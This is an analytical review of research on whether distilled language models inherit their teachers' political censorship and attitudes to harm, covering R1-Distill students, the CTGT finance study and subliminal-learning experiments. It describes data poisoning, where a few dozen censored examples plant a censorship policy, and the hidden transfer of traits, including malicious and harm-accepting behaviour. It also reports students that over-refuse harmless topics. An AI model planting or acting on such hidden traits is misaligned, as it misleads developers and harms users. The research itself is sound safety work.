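It is unclear where the 15 to 30 censored replies came from. Five of the six students started from pretrained models, which may already have learned some refusals from web text. The closest thing to a Qwen baseline is QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, which clearly refused 13 of the 10,030 prompts, again mostly about Tiananmen Square. A Qwen student could therefore produce a few such refusals without learning them from R1. But QwQ-32B went through extensive training of its own, so its refusals don't establish how the pretrained Qwen models would have responded.

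### Thirty censored examples about Taiwan

The low rates could mean that political censorship is hard to distil, or that DeepSeek's training data contained very little of it. Naseh and colleagues tested this by adding censored examples to a distillation set.

They took 1,000 reasoning samples that other researchers had compiled to train the s1 models and added 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 questions about Taiwan, each with R1's stock reply. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had instruction and safety training, on each version for five passes through the data. They also trained one student on the 1,000 samples alone. They then tested the students on 200 other Taiwan questions that R1 had censored. GPT-4.1 judged the replies, counting outright refusals and slogans that did not answer the question, but not partial answers or factual errors.

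With 30 examples, which made up about 3% of the training data, the student censored 191 of the 200 questions, or 95.5%. With 10 examples, about 1% of the data, it censored 82.0%. Because R1 had censored all 200, the share of the gap closed with 30 examples is

$$g = \frac{95.5 - b}{100 - b}$$

This value is above 0.9 if the starting model censored fewer than 55% of the questions, which seems safe to assume because QwQ-32B rarely refused. By this measure, the student adopted nearly all of R1's policy on Taiwan.

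The form of the examples mattered more than their variety. Naseh and colleagues made two more sets of 10 examples. When they chose clearly worded questions from ten different subtopics, the student censored 84.5% of the test questions, compared with 82.0% for random examples, a difference that could be due to chance. When they replaced every stock statement with one fixed refusal, the rate rose to 98.5%. They suggest that a single repeated sentence is easier to memorise. Some of the increase may also come from the grading, because GPT-4.1 had to decide whether a stock statement counted as an answer but was unlikely to misjudge the fixed refusal.

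The students' reasoning ability changed little. The scores below are the share of questions each model answered correctly. AIME 2024 is a maths competition with 30 problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500 has 500 maths problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.7% | 33.8% | 77.0% |
| No censored examples | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
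| 1 censored example | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
| 10 censored examples | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| 30 censored examples | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

All six students trained on censored examples scored 1.8 to 4.6 points lower on MATH-500 than the student trained without any. But the drop was as large with one example as with ten, and a single reply about Taiwan is unlikely to have made a student worse at maths. The student without censored examples may have scored higher by chance. A developer who checked only these scores would not learn that a student's policy on Taiwan had changed.

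### Spread beyond Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues also tested the students on 200 questions from ten other categories that R1 censors. The students censored more of these questions as the number of Taiwan examples grew, although less often than questions about Taiwan.

This result is more simply explained by the student learning too broad a rule than by it working out the rest of R1's policy from a small part. The other training samples were reasoning problems, so the Taiwan examples were probably almost the only political questions in the data, and nothing showed the student where the censorship should stop. R1 censored every question in both political test sets, so a student that gave a stock reply to anything about China would look like a perfect copy of R1. The same problem arose with the students trained on o1-mini's plain refusals. Harmless questions about Taiwanese food, or critical ones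 about another government, would have shown whether a student had copied its teacher's policy or learned a broader rule.

The students skipped reasoning on a wider range of questions than they censored. On ordinary questions in biology, chemistry and physics, students trained on more censored examples more often answered without reasoning first. Their answers were not necessarily wrong, but the developer of a reasoning model would not want it to skip this step. The pattern also suggests that the students learned to leave the reasoning section empty and to give the political reply as partly separate habits.

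This part of the study applies most directly to proprietary teachers, because the method needs only text. If a developer collects 1,000 replies from a proprietary model and ten of them are similar refusals on one subject, the student could learn to refuse most questions on that subject. This could happen by accident, since ten replies are easy to overlook. How far the result holds for larger datasets is less clear, because Naseh and colleagues kept the other 1,000 samples fixed and so can't say whether the number of censored examples matters or their proportion. The difference would be large in DeepSeek's set of about 800,000 samples, where 1% would be 8,000 examples rather than ten.

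The experiment also doesn't test training data that contains no political questions. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a test with such data, in which the AI company CTGT trained a model on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash to see whether censorship would carry over.

### A list of refused topics from the 70B student

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the only one of the six official students whose starting model was safety-trained. They found many refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and described the pattern as consistent with deliberate censorship training.

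The researchers searched for refused topics instead of using a fixed list of questions. The model proposed topics, and each topic led to related ones. To test each new topic separately, the researchers had the model write six requests for help and then respond to them. They counted a topic as refused if the model failed at either stage in at least half of the cases. On Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers have published its safety data, the search found more than 80% of the 36 topics that the model had learned to refuse.

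In the 70B student, the search found refusals in every China-sensitive category that Rager and colleagues list, including Taiwan and Tibet, protests, human rights, COVID-19 and the Chinese political system. The refused topics included Xi Jinping, "national leaders" and any content that might harm China's image. A search of the starting model, Llama-3.3-70B, found none of these categories. The student's refusal policy also changed outside politics. It refused requests about drug use, academic dishonesty and workplace problems, topics that don't appear among the starting model's refusals.

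The comparison with the starting model is weaker than it looks. A tick in the results table is supposed to mean that a model complied. But Rager and colleagues also simply asked the 70B student which topics it refuses, and the column for that method has ticks for the same China-sensitive categories that the student refused in the full search. A tick therefore seems to mean only that a method found no refusal. Llama-3.3-70B may never have generated Xi Jinping as a forbidden topic, in which case nobody tested its response to questions about him.

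*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* fills part of this gap by testing both models on the same 3,600 political prompts. In one version of the test, the prompts openly make a contentious request, while in the other they only ask whether the model can answer questions about the topic.

| Complete refusals | Llama-3.3-70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit political prompts | 32.5% | 25.8% |
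| Questions that only name the topic | 0.9% | 11.8% |

The student refused fewer explicit requests than its starting model but about twelve times as many mild questions. One would expect this increase from a model that has learned to refuse certain topics, whatever the user asks about them.

R1's policy on China probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Half of the prompts come from tweets that had been removed or blocked in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. The other half adapt sensitive Chinese subjects to six countries, including China. If those six countries have equal shares, about 300 of the 3,600 prompts concern China. The student refused about 425, so at least 125 of its refusals must then have been to questions about other countries. The learned caution had therefore spread, as it did in the Taiwan experiment.

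### Conflicting rates for the same students

Two other tests also found far more censorship than Naseh and colleagues did. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) gave 1,455 sensitive prompts to three of the Qwen students. The students used refusal phrases in 25% of replies at 1.5 billion parameters, 32% at 7 billion and 44% at 32 billion. They skipped their reasoning on 60% to 75% of the prompts. The second test comes from Perplexity, which makes a version of the 70B student trained not to refuse political questions. In Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, the original student scores 80.53 on a "China Censorship" test and the retrained version scores 0.2. Perplexity had a product to promote and chose the questions itself, but other researchers' results for the original student also point to substantial censorship.

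| Source | Students | Prompts | What counts as censorship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | All six | 10,030 English questions that R1 censored | Refusals and stock statements | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Cyberey and Evans | Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 32B | 1,455 prompts sensitive in China | Refusal phrases | 25% to 44% |
| *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* | Llama 70B | 3,600 questions naming topics from several countries | Complete refusals | 11.8% |
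| Perplexity | Llama 70B | Over 1,000 questions in several languages | Evasive or overly sanitised answers | 80.5% |
| Rager and colleagues | Llama 70B | Requests on topics from a search, mostly in Chinese | Failure in at least half of six requests | A list of topics, no overall rate |

Definitions can change such rates greatly, even for R1 itself. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, also taken from China Digital Times. R1 returned an error message or an empty reply for 1.9% of the topics, and an answer containing none of the topic's key words for another 11.1%. In the 30-question test by Naseh and colleagues, R1 censored more than 90% of questions in most categories. Naseh and colleagues would count a slogan about Taiwan as censorship, but Qiu and colleagues would not, because it contains the word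 "Taiwan".

This helps to explain Perplexity's high figure. Perplexity might count an answer that discusses a protest but leaves out the deaths as overly sanitised, while Naseh and colleagues would probably treat it as a partial answer. But definitions can't explain why Cyberey and Evans found plain refusals about a hundred times as often as Naseh and colleagues did, because both teams count them.

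The choice of prompts doesn't explain that gap either. Harmful requests are unlikely to explain the refusals Cyberey and Evans found, even though many of their prompts came from the public set that Naseh and colleagues had rejected for containing such requests. Cyberey and Evans's students refused only 7% to 26% of plainly harmful prompts and skipped their reasoning on no more than about 5% of them. Naseh and colleagues' prompts should have been more likely to reveal R1's policy, since R1 had censored every one.

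### The effect of an empty reasoning section

The most likely explanation is the prompt format. An R1-Distill model normally starts its reply with a marker that opens the reasoning section. Cyberey and Evans used a format that let the student close that section immediately. DeepSeek recommends a slightly different format, which pushes the model to reason. Naseh and colleagues used DeepSeek's recommended temperature, which controls how random the replies are, but they don't state their prompt format. If they also used DeepSeek's recommended format, their students could rarely have skipped the reasoning.

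In the Qwen students that Cyberey and Evans tested, more than 95% of refusals on sensitive prompts had an empty reasoning section. Rager and colleagues found no reasoning in 96% of a sample of refusals from the 70B Llama student. Yet when Naseh and colleagues tested that same student, all of its about 15 censored replies included reasoning. The choice of questions can't easily explain so large a difference in the same model.

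It could also explain the odd self-introductions. If the format had already opened a reasoning section, a student that would otherwise have given a stock reply immediately might have put stock text in that section and then refused. This is a guess, but it would explain why the "reasoning" in the published example contains no reasoning about the question.

An empty reasoning section doesn't cause refusals on its own. When Rager and colleagues forced one on the 70B student for 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. R1's students seem instead to have learned R1's pattern of responding to sensitive subjects with no reasoning and a stock reply. The pretrained Qwen models had no reasoning section before DeepSeek fine-tuned them, so they must have learned from DeepSeek's data to leave it empty on sensitive subjects. This pattern is therefore better evidence of transfer than the refusal rate,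 which could partly reflect Chinese web text from pretraining.

Language may account for some of the remaining difference. Most of the topics Rager and colleagues published are in Chinese, and the student received its instructions for those topics in Chinese, while Naseh and colleagues tested the students only in English. Numerical precision could also matter. Rager and colleagues found that Perplexity's altered 70B model answered questions on Chinese politics at its normal precision but refused several groups of them after its weights were rounded to 8 bits to save memory.

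So the two sets of findings are probably compatible. The 70B student took on part of R1's political policy but follows it mostly when it replies without reasoning. When it reasons, it usually gives an answer that Naseh and colleagues would not count as censored. The evidence is still indirect because the two groups used different questions and setups. Asking the student the same 10,030 questions in both formats, and asking Llama-3.3-70B for comparison, would test this directly.

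## DeepSeek V4 Flash as a finance teacher for GPT-OSS-120B

When Naseh and colleagues mixed ten censored replies into 1,000 training samples, their student model learned to censor most questions about Taiwan. A developer who wants a model for financial analysis would have no reason to collect replies about Taiwan. In July 2026 CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, published a test of this more ordinary case, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B and report that the student took on none of the teacher's political censorship.

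GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model that OpenAI had already trained to refuse some requests. According to its model card, *gpt oss*, it is designed to follow OpenAI's safety policies by default. But it answers most questions about Chinese politics fairly completely, so those questions can serve as disagreement prompts.

### A hint at the first mistake

Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's chief executive, outlined the training method on the forum Hacker News, posting as cgorlla in *Show HN*. It develops an earlier technique called HINT-SD:

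1. GPT-OSS-120B works through a finance problem and gets it wrong.
2. The developers' software finds the point where the reasoning first fails.
3. A teacher writes a short hint, which the software inserts at that point.
4. The reasoning continues from there, now with the hint's help.
5. Training pushes the student towards the corrected continuation, using reverse KL over about the next 100 tokens.

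CTGT trained two students this way. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the hints for one, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote its own hints for the other. The self-taught student is the kind of control that Jahan and Sun's medical experiment lacked.

It matters a good deal who wrote the continuation in step 4. Yu and colleagues describe their student as trained on DeepSeek's continuations. A more detailed account by a security company, Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, has DeepSeek writing only the hint and the student continuing by itself, with the hint's author as the only intended difference between the two students. If Penligent is right, the target probabilities in both cases probably came from GPT-OSS-120B after it had read the hint. The loss would then be roughly

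$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t=k+1}^{k+100} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{GPT-OSS}}(\cdot \mid x, h, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the student's reasoning, $k$ the position of the mistake and $h$ the hint. DeepSeek's influence on this loss comes only through $h$, a sentence or so about discounted cash flow or option pricing.

The dataset was also tiny. Penligent reports 176 examples for this stage, or about 17,600 tokens per pass if each example is 100 tokens long. A supervised stage used another 181 completions. If DeepSeek wrote those, the student saw more of DeepSeek's text, but still far less than the 800,000 samples used to train the R1-Distill models.

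### Finance scores

GPT-OSS-120B did about as well when taught with its own hints as with DeepSeek's. Penligent reports scores for three random seeds on FinanceReasoning, a test with 238 questions. The student scored 84.03%, 83.19% and 82.35% with DeepSeek's hints, and 83.61%, 82.35% and 81.93% with its own. The differences are one, two and one questions, and none is statistically significant. So DeepSeek seems to have contributed very little on this task that GPT-OSS-120B could not supply itself, which makes a large transfer of anything else less likely.

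The self-taught student did use 12.5% fewer tokens, averaged over the seeds, so the choice of hint-writer may have affected how long the student reasons.

CTGT also advertises that its self-taught model beat two larger ones, Kimi K3 (81.93%) and Inkling (65.13%), when each model was limited to 8,000 tokens per problem. Much of that lead comes from finishing more problems within the limit, since unfinished answers counted as wrong. The CTGT model completed 98.7% of the problems, Kimi K3 90.76% and Inkling 71.01%. With 100,000 tokens per problem, Kimi K3 scored 89.92%.

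### Matched questions about China and elsewhere

To test for censorship, Yu and colleagues wrote 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair has one question about China and one of the same form about somewhere else, which helps distinguish a model that avoids all painful subjects from one that avoids China's. For example, they matched Tiananmen Square with the Gwangju massacre in South Korea, and Taiwan with Kosovo. Half of the pairs are plainly political, and the other half concern economic events with political weight, such as a freeze on deposits at village banks in Henan, which they matched with the bail-in of banks in Cyprus.

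Each model gave one reply per prompt. Four models from American companies judged the replies: Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Penligent, each judge rated how faithfully a reply dealt with a set of reference facts, from 0 to 100, and the censorship score is 100 minus the average rating. The matched gap is the censorship score on the Chinese question minus the score on its partner.

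For example, one pair of questions covers the famine during the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. On the Great Leap Forward, V4 Flash blamed bad weather and poor management and would not give a death toll. The judges rated the reply 35, 30, 40 and 8, an average of 28.25, so its censorship score is 71.75. On the Holodomor, V4 Flash named Stalin and forced collectivisation. That reply averaged 81.5, for a censorship score of 18.5 and a gap of about 53 points. A human reviewer rated the two replies 20 and 75, a gap of 55. When asked about the Great Leap Forward, the student with DeepSeek's hints described collectivisation and inflated grain quotas, and its reply averaged 91.75.

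According to cgorlla, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human ratings, so they are probably good enough to detect censorship as heavy as the teacher's. CTGT ran the teacher on its own machines because some commercial hosts filter these prompts themselves, and their filtering could be mistaken for DeepSeek's policy.

The table gives average results. The first three columns of figures cover the 76 political pairs, except a few for which CTGT had no valid result, and the last column covers both halves of the test.

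| Model | China questions | Matched questions | Gap, political pairs | Gap, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 | +32.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untouched | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 | +3.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, own hints | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 | +3.70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek's hints | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 | +2.58 |

On the political pairs, the share of the gap closed is

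$$g = \frac{-1.39 - 0.43}{45.45 - 0.43} \approx -0.04$$

which is indistinguishable from no change. CTGT had valid results for only 73 of the student's 76 political pairs, but this hardly matters. If all three missing pairs had shown the teacher's average gap, the student's would have been +0.46, almost exactly the starting model's.

Yu and colleagues put the teacher's result at roughly seven standard deviations above chance. The figure covers all 152 pairs, although cgorlla applies it to the political half. It seems to measure how many pairs had a positive gap, not how large the gaps were. An unbiased model should have a positive gap on about 76 pairs, with a standard deviation of 6.2. The teacher had one on 79% of pairs, or about 120, which is 7.1 standard deviations above 76. The student with DeepSeek's hints had one on 55%, about 1.2 standard deviations above. Some pairs reword the same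 topic, so the true figures are somewhat lower, but V4 Flash's censorship is not in doubt.

The averages also imply that, on the economic pairs alone, the teacher's gap was about 19 points and the gap for each version of GPT-OSS-120B was about 7. The untouched model's gap can't come from DeepSeek. That model may have less information about Henan's village banks than about the Cypriot crisis, in which case the score measures missing information as if it were censorship. The economic half of the test matters most to a bank, but it is also where the teacher and the starting model are hardest to tell apart.

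### Transfer too small or too patchy to see

The size of the effect this test could have missed depends on how much the gap varies from one pair to the next. If the standard deviation is 20 points, which is only a guess, the difference between the student and the starting model has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The student could then have moved nearly 5 points towards its teacher, a tenth of the distance between them, without the test detecting it. The test rules out large transfer under any reasonable guess for the standard deviation.

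Transfer on only two or three topics would be harder to detect and could be indistinguishable from noise. If the student had adopted the teacher's full censorship of one topic, its score on one question would have risen from about 16 to about 71, but the average gap would have risen by less than a point.

CTGT has since found a model with this pattern. In August 2026 it ran the same test on Ox Alpha, a model whose origins it was trying to work out. According to a note by an AI agent, Foma (2026), the average gap was 7.42 points, of which seven topics accounted for 7.39 and the other 68 pairs for almost none. Ox Alpha matched V4 Flash on questions about Xi Jinping and GPT-OSS-120B on questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan. The finance student's averages should therefore be read alongside its individual replies, which CTGT has published.

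The question set also omits some topics. One commenter on Hacker News noticed that it has nothing on Hong Kong. Because the test uses only one reply per prompt, it could also easily miss a student model that censors a topic one time in ten.

### Was the result obvious?

The main objection on Hacker News was that the result was predictable. CTGT checked that its finance data had no China-sensitive content, so the student never saw DeepSeek censor anything. One commenter compared the experiment to training on forestry texts and then finding no censorship. Another argued that the experiment was too narrow to support the title of cgorlla's post, which said that distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS "doesn't transfer censorship".

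A user called siddarthpm, apparently the co-author Siddarth Mamidanna, replied that the lack of political content was deliberate. If the training data had included censored replies, the student could have learned censorship from them directly. Leaving them out allowed a test for subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. Researchers had already shown this effect using a teacher with a preference for owls that generated only number sequences. A student trained on those sequences developed the same preference.

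The reply is right about what such a test has to exclude, but this was a weak test of subliminal learning. The owl effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model and was not reliable between different ones. cgorlla acknowledged that existing research therefore predicted no transfer from DeepSeek to GPT-OSS. The student may also have seen nothing of DeepSeek's except short hints. A null result was therefore likely whether or not subliminal learning is a real risk in larger distillation projects. The next section discusses whether hidden transfer can cross families at all.

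A positive control would have helped. CTGT could have given a copy of GPT-OSS-120B some artificial bias, had it write the hints, and checked whether the bias reached the student. If it had, the null result with DeepSeek would be evidence about how model family affects transfer. If it hadn't, the likelier explanation would be that a few hundred short corrections can't transfer a bias from any teacher. Training another student on DeepSeek's complete finance solutions would have shown whether the amount of teacher text matters.

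The design best supports the practical conclusion that a company can expect its model to answer political questions much as before if it uses V4 Flash to correct the model's finance mistakes and keeps political material out of the data. Gorlla defended the study in roughly these terms, saying that most companies distil for narrow tasks and that officials in Washington were discussing the danger without data. The defence is fair, but the result is modest and does not extend to general chat data, where a handful of censored replies could get in unnoticed.

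### One pairing, and a company with something to sell

The study covers one teacher, one main student and one kind of task. CTGT's smaller GPT-OSS-20B models don't broaden that scope, because the 20B student learned from its own hints and fewer than half of its political pairs gave valid results.

Semafor reports that CTGT did not test prompts that trigger general safety rules, so its results don't show whether GPT-OSS-120B lost any of the refusals OpenAI had trained into it. The only evidence is an anecdote from a Hacker News user, who tried a drug-related finance question in CTGT's online demonstration and reported that both models declined it.

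CTGT also has a commercial interest, because it sells distilled models to financial firms that are nervous about Chinese ones. That interest is less direct than it might be, since the models it sells do not use Chinese models, according to Semafor. A finding that self-teaching works just as well also gives customers little reason to want a Chinese teacher.

Outsiders can check the scoring because CTGT released the prompts, the replies and the judges' ratings. They can't check the training. CTGT released the weights of its self-taught 20B finance model but, according to Penligent, not the trained weights behind the main comparison. People can spot-check the 120B student by asking it a few questions through the demonstration, but this doesn't replace running a new set of prompts.

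The method would suit a proprietary teacher. If the teacher only has to write a hint, a developer could get one from Claude or GPT as ordinary text, and the student's own family would supply the token probabilities. Since so little of the teacher's writing would reach the student, the starting model's refusal policy would probably change less than it would after training on thousands of complete answers. CTGT's result is consistent with this, but CTGT used an open-weight teacher that it ran itself.

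Gorlla announced that CTGT would next try a Chinese teacher with a "Chinese-lineage base like Qwen", where he thought transfer was more likely. No such study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. It would be useful, but it may not settle the question about subliminal learning, because Qwen and DeepSeek's V4 models come from different companies, and both being Chinese doesn't mean they share a base model. A student built from one of DeepSeek's own pretrained models would be a much better test.

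## Correct answers from teachers with opposite attitudes to harm

CTGT found that GPT-OSS-120B took on none of DeepSeek's censorship from finance hints. This fitted most earlier research on subliminal learning, in which traits passed through unrelated data reliably only between models with the same base model. Tang and Yen (2026) reported a clear exception in *Imprinting*. They trained student models on correct answers to science questions, and the students' willingness to risk harming people depended on which version of the teacher had written the answers, even across model families. But the students' refusals did not follow the teacher in any consistent way.

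### From owls to other model families

In the original owl experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher its preference through an instruction such as "You love owls", which the student never saw, and discarded number sequences that referred to the trait. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student even mentioned owls in answers to everyday questions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface, so it isn't limited to small open-weight models.

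A shared base model matters because teacher and student then start from nearly the same weights. A small training step that brings the student's number sequences closer to the teacher's also tends to bring the rest of its behaviour closer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports more specifically that an instruction to love an animal works much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the acquired trait. Different families represent concepts differently in their activations, so numbers that make one model favour owls may not have that effect on another.

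Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. After a Qwen student had learned from the number sequences of a Qwen teacher with malicious instructions, 45.2% of its replies were malicious. In all six pairings of different families, the rate stayed below 1%. (Llama students barely reacted to a Llama teacher either, so a shared base model doesn't guarantee transfer.)

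Some transfer occurs between different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small pretrained models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which were developed separately, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. They also cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences crossed families through filtered prose, which can transmit more than numbers can. Worked answers to science questions are also prose, and they resemble what a developer would collect from a proprietary teacher.

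### Two versions of one teacher

Tang and Yen started with two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and made a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding version of each. They used only 22 unfinished sentences about decisions, each with two possible endings. One sentence is about a change with a two per cent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat two per cent as low enough. While they trained a version towards one ending, they pushed its activations towards the other, so it had to learn the ending more firmly. They trained a control version on sentences of the same form about neutral matters, such as whether to record distances in metres or feet.

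The results come from ManagerBench, a test in which a model runs an operation and has to choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Harm avoidance is the share of these cases in which the model avoids the harm. Qwen3-32B scored 50.6% as released, 24.9% in its harm-accepting version and 56.3% in its harm-avoiding version. Mistral-Small scored 36.8%, 21.2% and 48.0%, in the same order.

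All versions then answered science and technical questions from two public datasets. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and used each version's first correct answer. This left 6,943 questions for the Qwen3-32B teachers. The training data had the same questions for each version of a teacher and contained no harmful requests or refusals.

The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. The first two were instruction-tuned releases, and Granite already refused most harmful requests before distillation. Ministral has the same developer as the teacher Mistral-Small, and Qwen2.5 has the same developer as the teacher Qwen3-32B, so two of the six teacher-student pairs shared a developer and the other four combined different model families.

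### How far apart the students ended up

For each pairing, the gap is the harm avoidance of the student that learned from the harm-avoiding teacher minus that of the student that learned from the harm-accepting one. Dividing it by the same difference between the teachers gives a transfer ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{HA}_{\text{student}}^{\text{avoid}} - \text{HA}_{\text{student}}^{\text{accept}}}{\text{HA}_{\text{teacher}}^{\text{avoid}} - \text{HA}_{\text{teacher}}^{\text{accept}}}$$

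The denominator is 31.4 points for the Qwen3-32B teachers and 26.8 for the Mistral-Small teachers.

| Teacher | Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 | 0.75 |
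| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 30.8% | 44.3% | 13.6 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 10.4% | 16.4% | 6.0 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 30.3% | 30.7% | 0.3 | 0.01 |

The two largest gaps, 27.72 points for Qwen2.5 and 23.48 for Granite, slightly overstate the effect. Tang and Yen repeated both experiments with two more random seeds and found gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The averages over all three runs are 23.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 19.6 for Granite. Even the smallest gap is far too large to be chance, and the Granite result shows that the effect can cross model families.

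In one published example, the students had to manage a delivery fleet. Faster routes would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both Granite students listed much the same benefits and drawbacks. The student with the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, partly because other companies already used them, while the other student kept to the safer routes.

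Ministral and Granite both ended up more careful than they had started, even with the harm-accepting Qwen3-32B teacher, because answers from the unmodified Qwen3-32B had raised harm avoidance even further, to 25.1% for Ministral and 44.7% for Granite. A developer who compared only the final Granite model with the original would conclude that distillation had made it safer.

Students of the harm-avoiding teachers also became more cautious when no person was at risk. ManagerBench includes cases where only property is at risk and the sensible choice is to carry on. The Granite student of the harm-avoiding Qwen3-32B teacher carried on in 81.7% of these cases, compared with 92.7% for the student of the harm-accepting teacher. This resembles over-refusal, although the model is choosing an action rather than declining a request.

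It is unclear why the Mistral-Small teachers had less effect. How closely the models are related doesn't explain it, since these teachers produced a larger difference between the Qwen2.5 students than between the Ministral students. However, each result comes from a single run, and runs can differ by nine points.

### Refusals that did not follow the teacher

The teacher's attitude had no consistent effect on how often students complied with harmful requests in the two tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. With Qwen3-32B as teacher, the Qwen2.5 students complied with 20.5% of HarmBench prompts after learning from the harm-accepting version and 22.0% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite the figures were 7.0% and 5.5%. Only Ministral differed much in the expected direction, at 39.0% and 29.5%. With Mistral-Small as teacher, all three students complied with more harmful requests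 after learning from the harm-avoiding version, by 5 to 7 percentage points on both tests.

The experiment can't show that refusals are harder to pass on than attitudes to risk, because the two Qwen3-32B teachers refused at nearly the same rate. They complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of the HarmBench prompts, a difference of one prompt in 200. On SORRY-Bench, their compliance differed by three prompts out of 440. Even a student that copied its teacher's refusals perfectly would therefore show no effect. The null result does show that a student can learn a new attitude to risk without a matching change in its refusals. This was already true of the teachers, whose training had changed their decisions on ManagerBench but barely changed their refusals.

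The unmodified teachers offer a better test, because Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small refuse at very different rates. Tang and Yen report the figures but did not analyse this comparison. Each cell gives harmful compliance on HarmBench, then on SORRY-Bench.

| Model | Before distillation | Answers from Qwen3-32B | Answers from Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | – | 4.5% / 29.1% | 19.0% / 54.3% |
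| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% / 34.1% | 21.0% / 48.9% | 26.5% / 44.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 39.0% / 68.0% | 32.0% / 57.7% | 43.5% / 67.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 10.5% / 32.7% | 9.0% / 24.5% | 5.5% / 25.0% |

After training on either teacher's answers, Qwen2.5 became more compliant and Granite less so. Only Ministral ended up clearly stricter with the stricter teacher, and it closed only 0.20 of the gap to Qwen3-32B on HarmBench and 0.26 on SORRY-Bench. Each result comes from a single run, and the two teachers' question sets may differ because each set depends on what that teacher's versions answered correctly. Still, the starting model seems to have mattered more than the teacher's refusal policy, as one might expect when the training data contain nothing to refuse.

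### The two per cent of tokens where the teachers differ

The two versions of Qwen3-32B wrote very similar answers, so Tang and Yen looked for the places where their next words would have differed. They used a method by Schrodi and colleagues, who had traced subliminal learning to a small set of divergence tokens. For a reply $y$ that teacher $a$ wrote to a prompt $x$, the token at position $t$ is a divergence token if it was $a$'s most likely choice but not the other teacher's:

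$$\arg\max_v\, p_a(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = y_t \neq \arg\max_v\, p_b(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

About 2% of positions met this condition. The most common divergence tokens were punctuation, formatting marks and words such as "the". Neither teacher's forty most common divergence tokens included a word about harm or safety. Whether a word was a divergence token also depended on context. The word "how" was one 35% of the time in the harm-accepting teacher's answers but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. A developer could not notice this pattern by reading the answers.

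Tang and Yen then retrained the students while leaving these positions out of the loss. As a control, they left out the same number of other positions, chosen at random. The table shows the gap in harm avoidance, in points.

| Student | Nothing excluded | Random positions excluded | Divergence tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.72 | 27.10 | 19.61 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.48 | 26.10 | 9.50 |

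Leaving out the divergence tokens cut the gap by 28% for Qwen2.5 and 64% for Granite compared with leaving out tokens at random, without a significant loss of accuracy on science questions. The Granite result is more convincing because its gap of 9.50 points is well below the gap in any of the three ordinary runs, while the Qwen2.5 gap of 19.61 points is within the range that changing the random seed produced.

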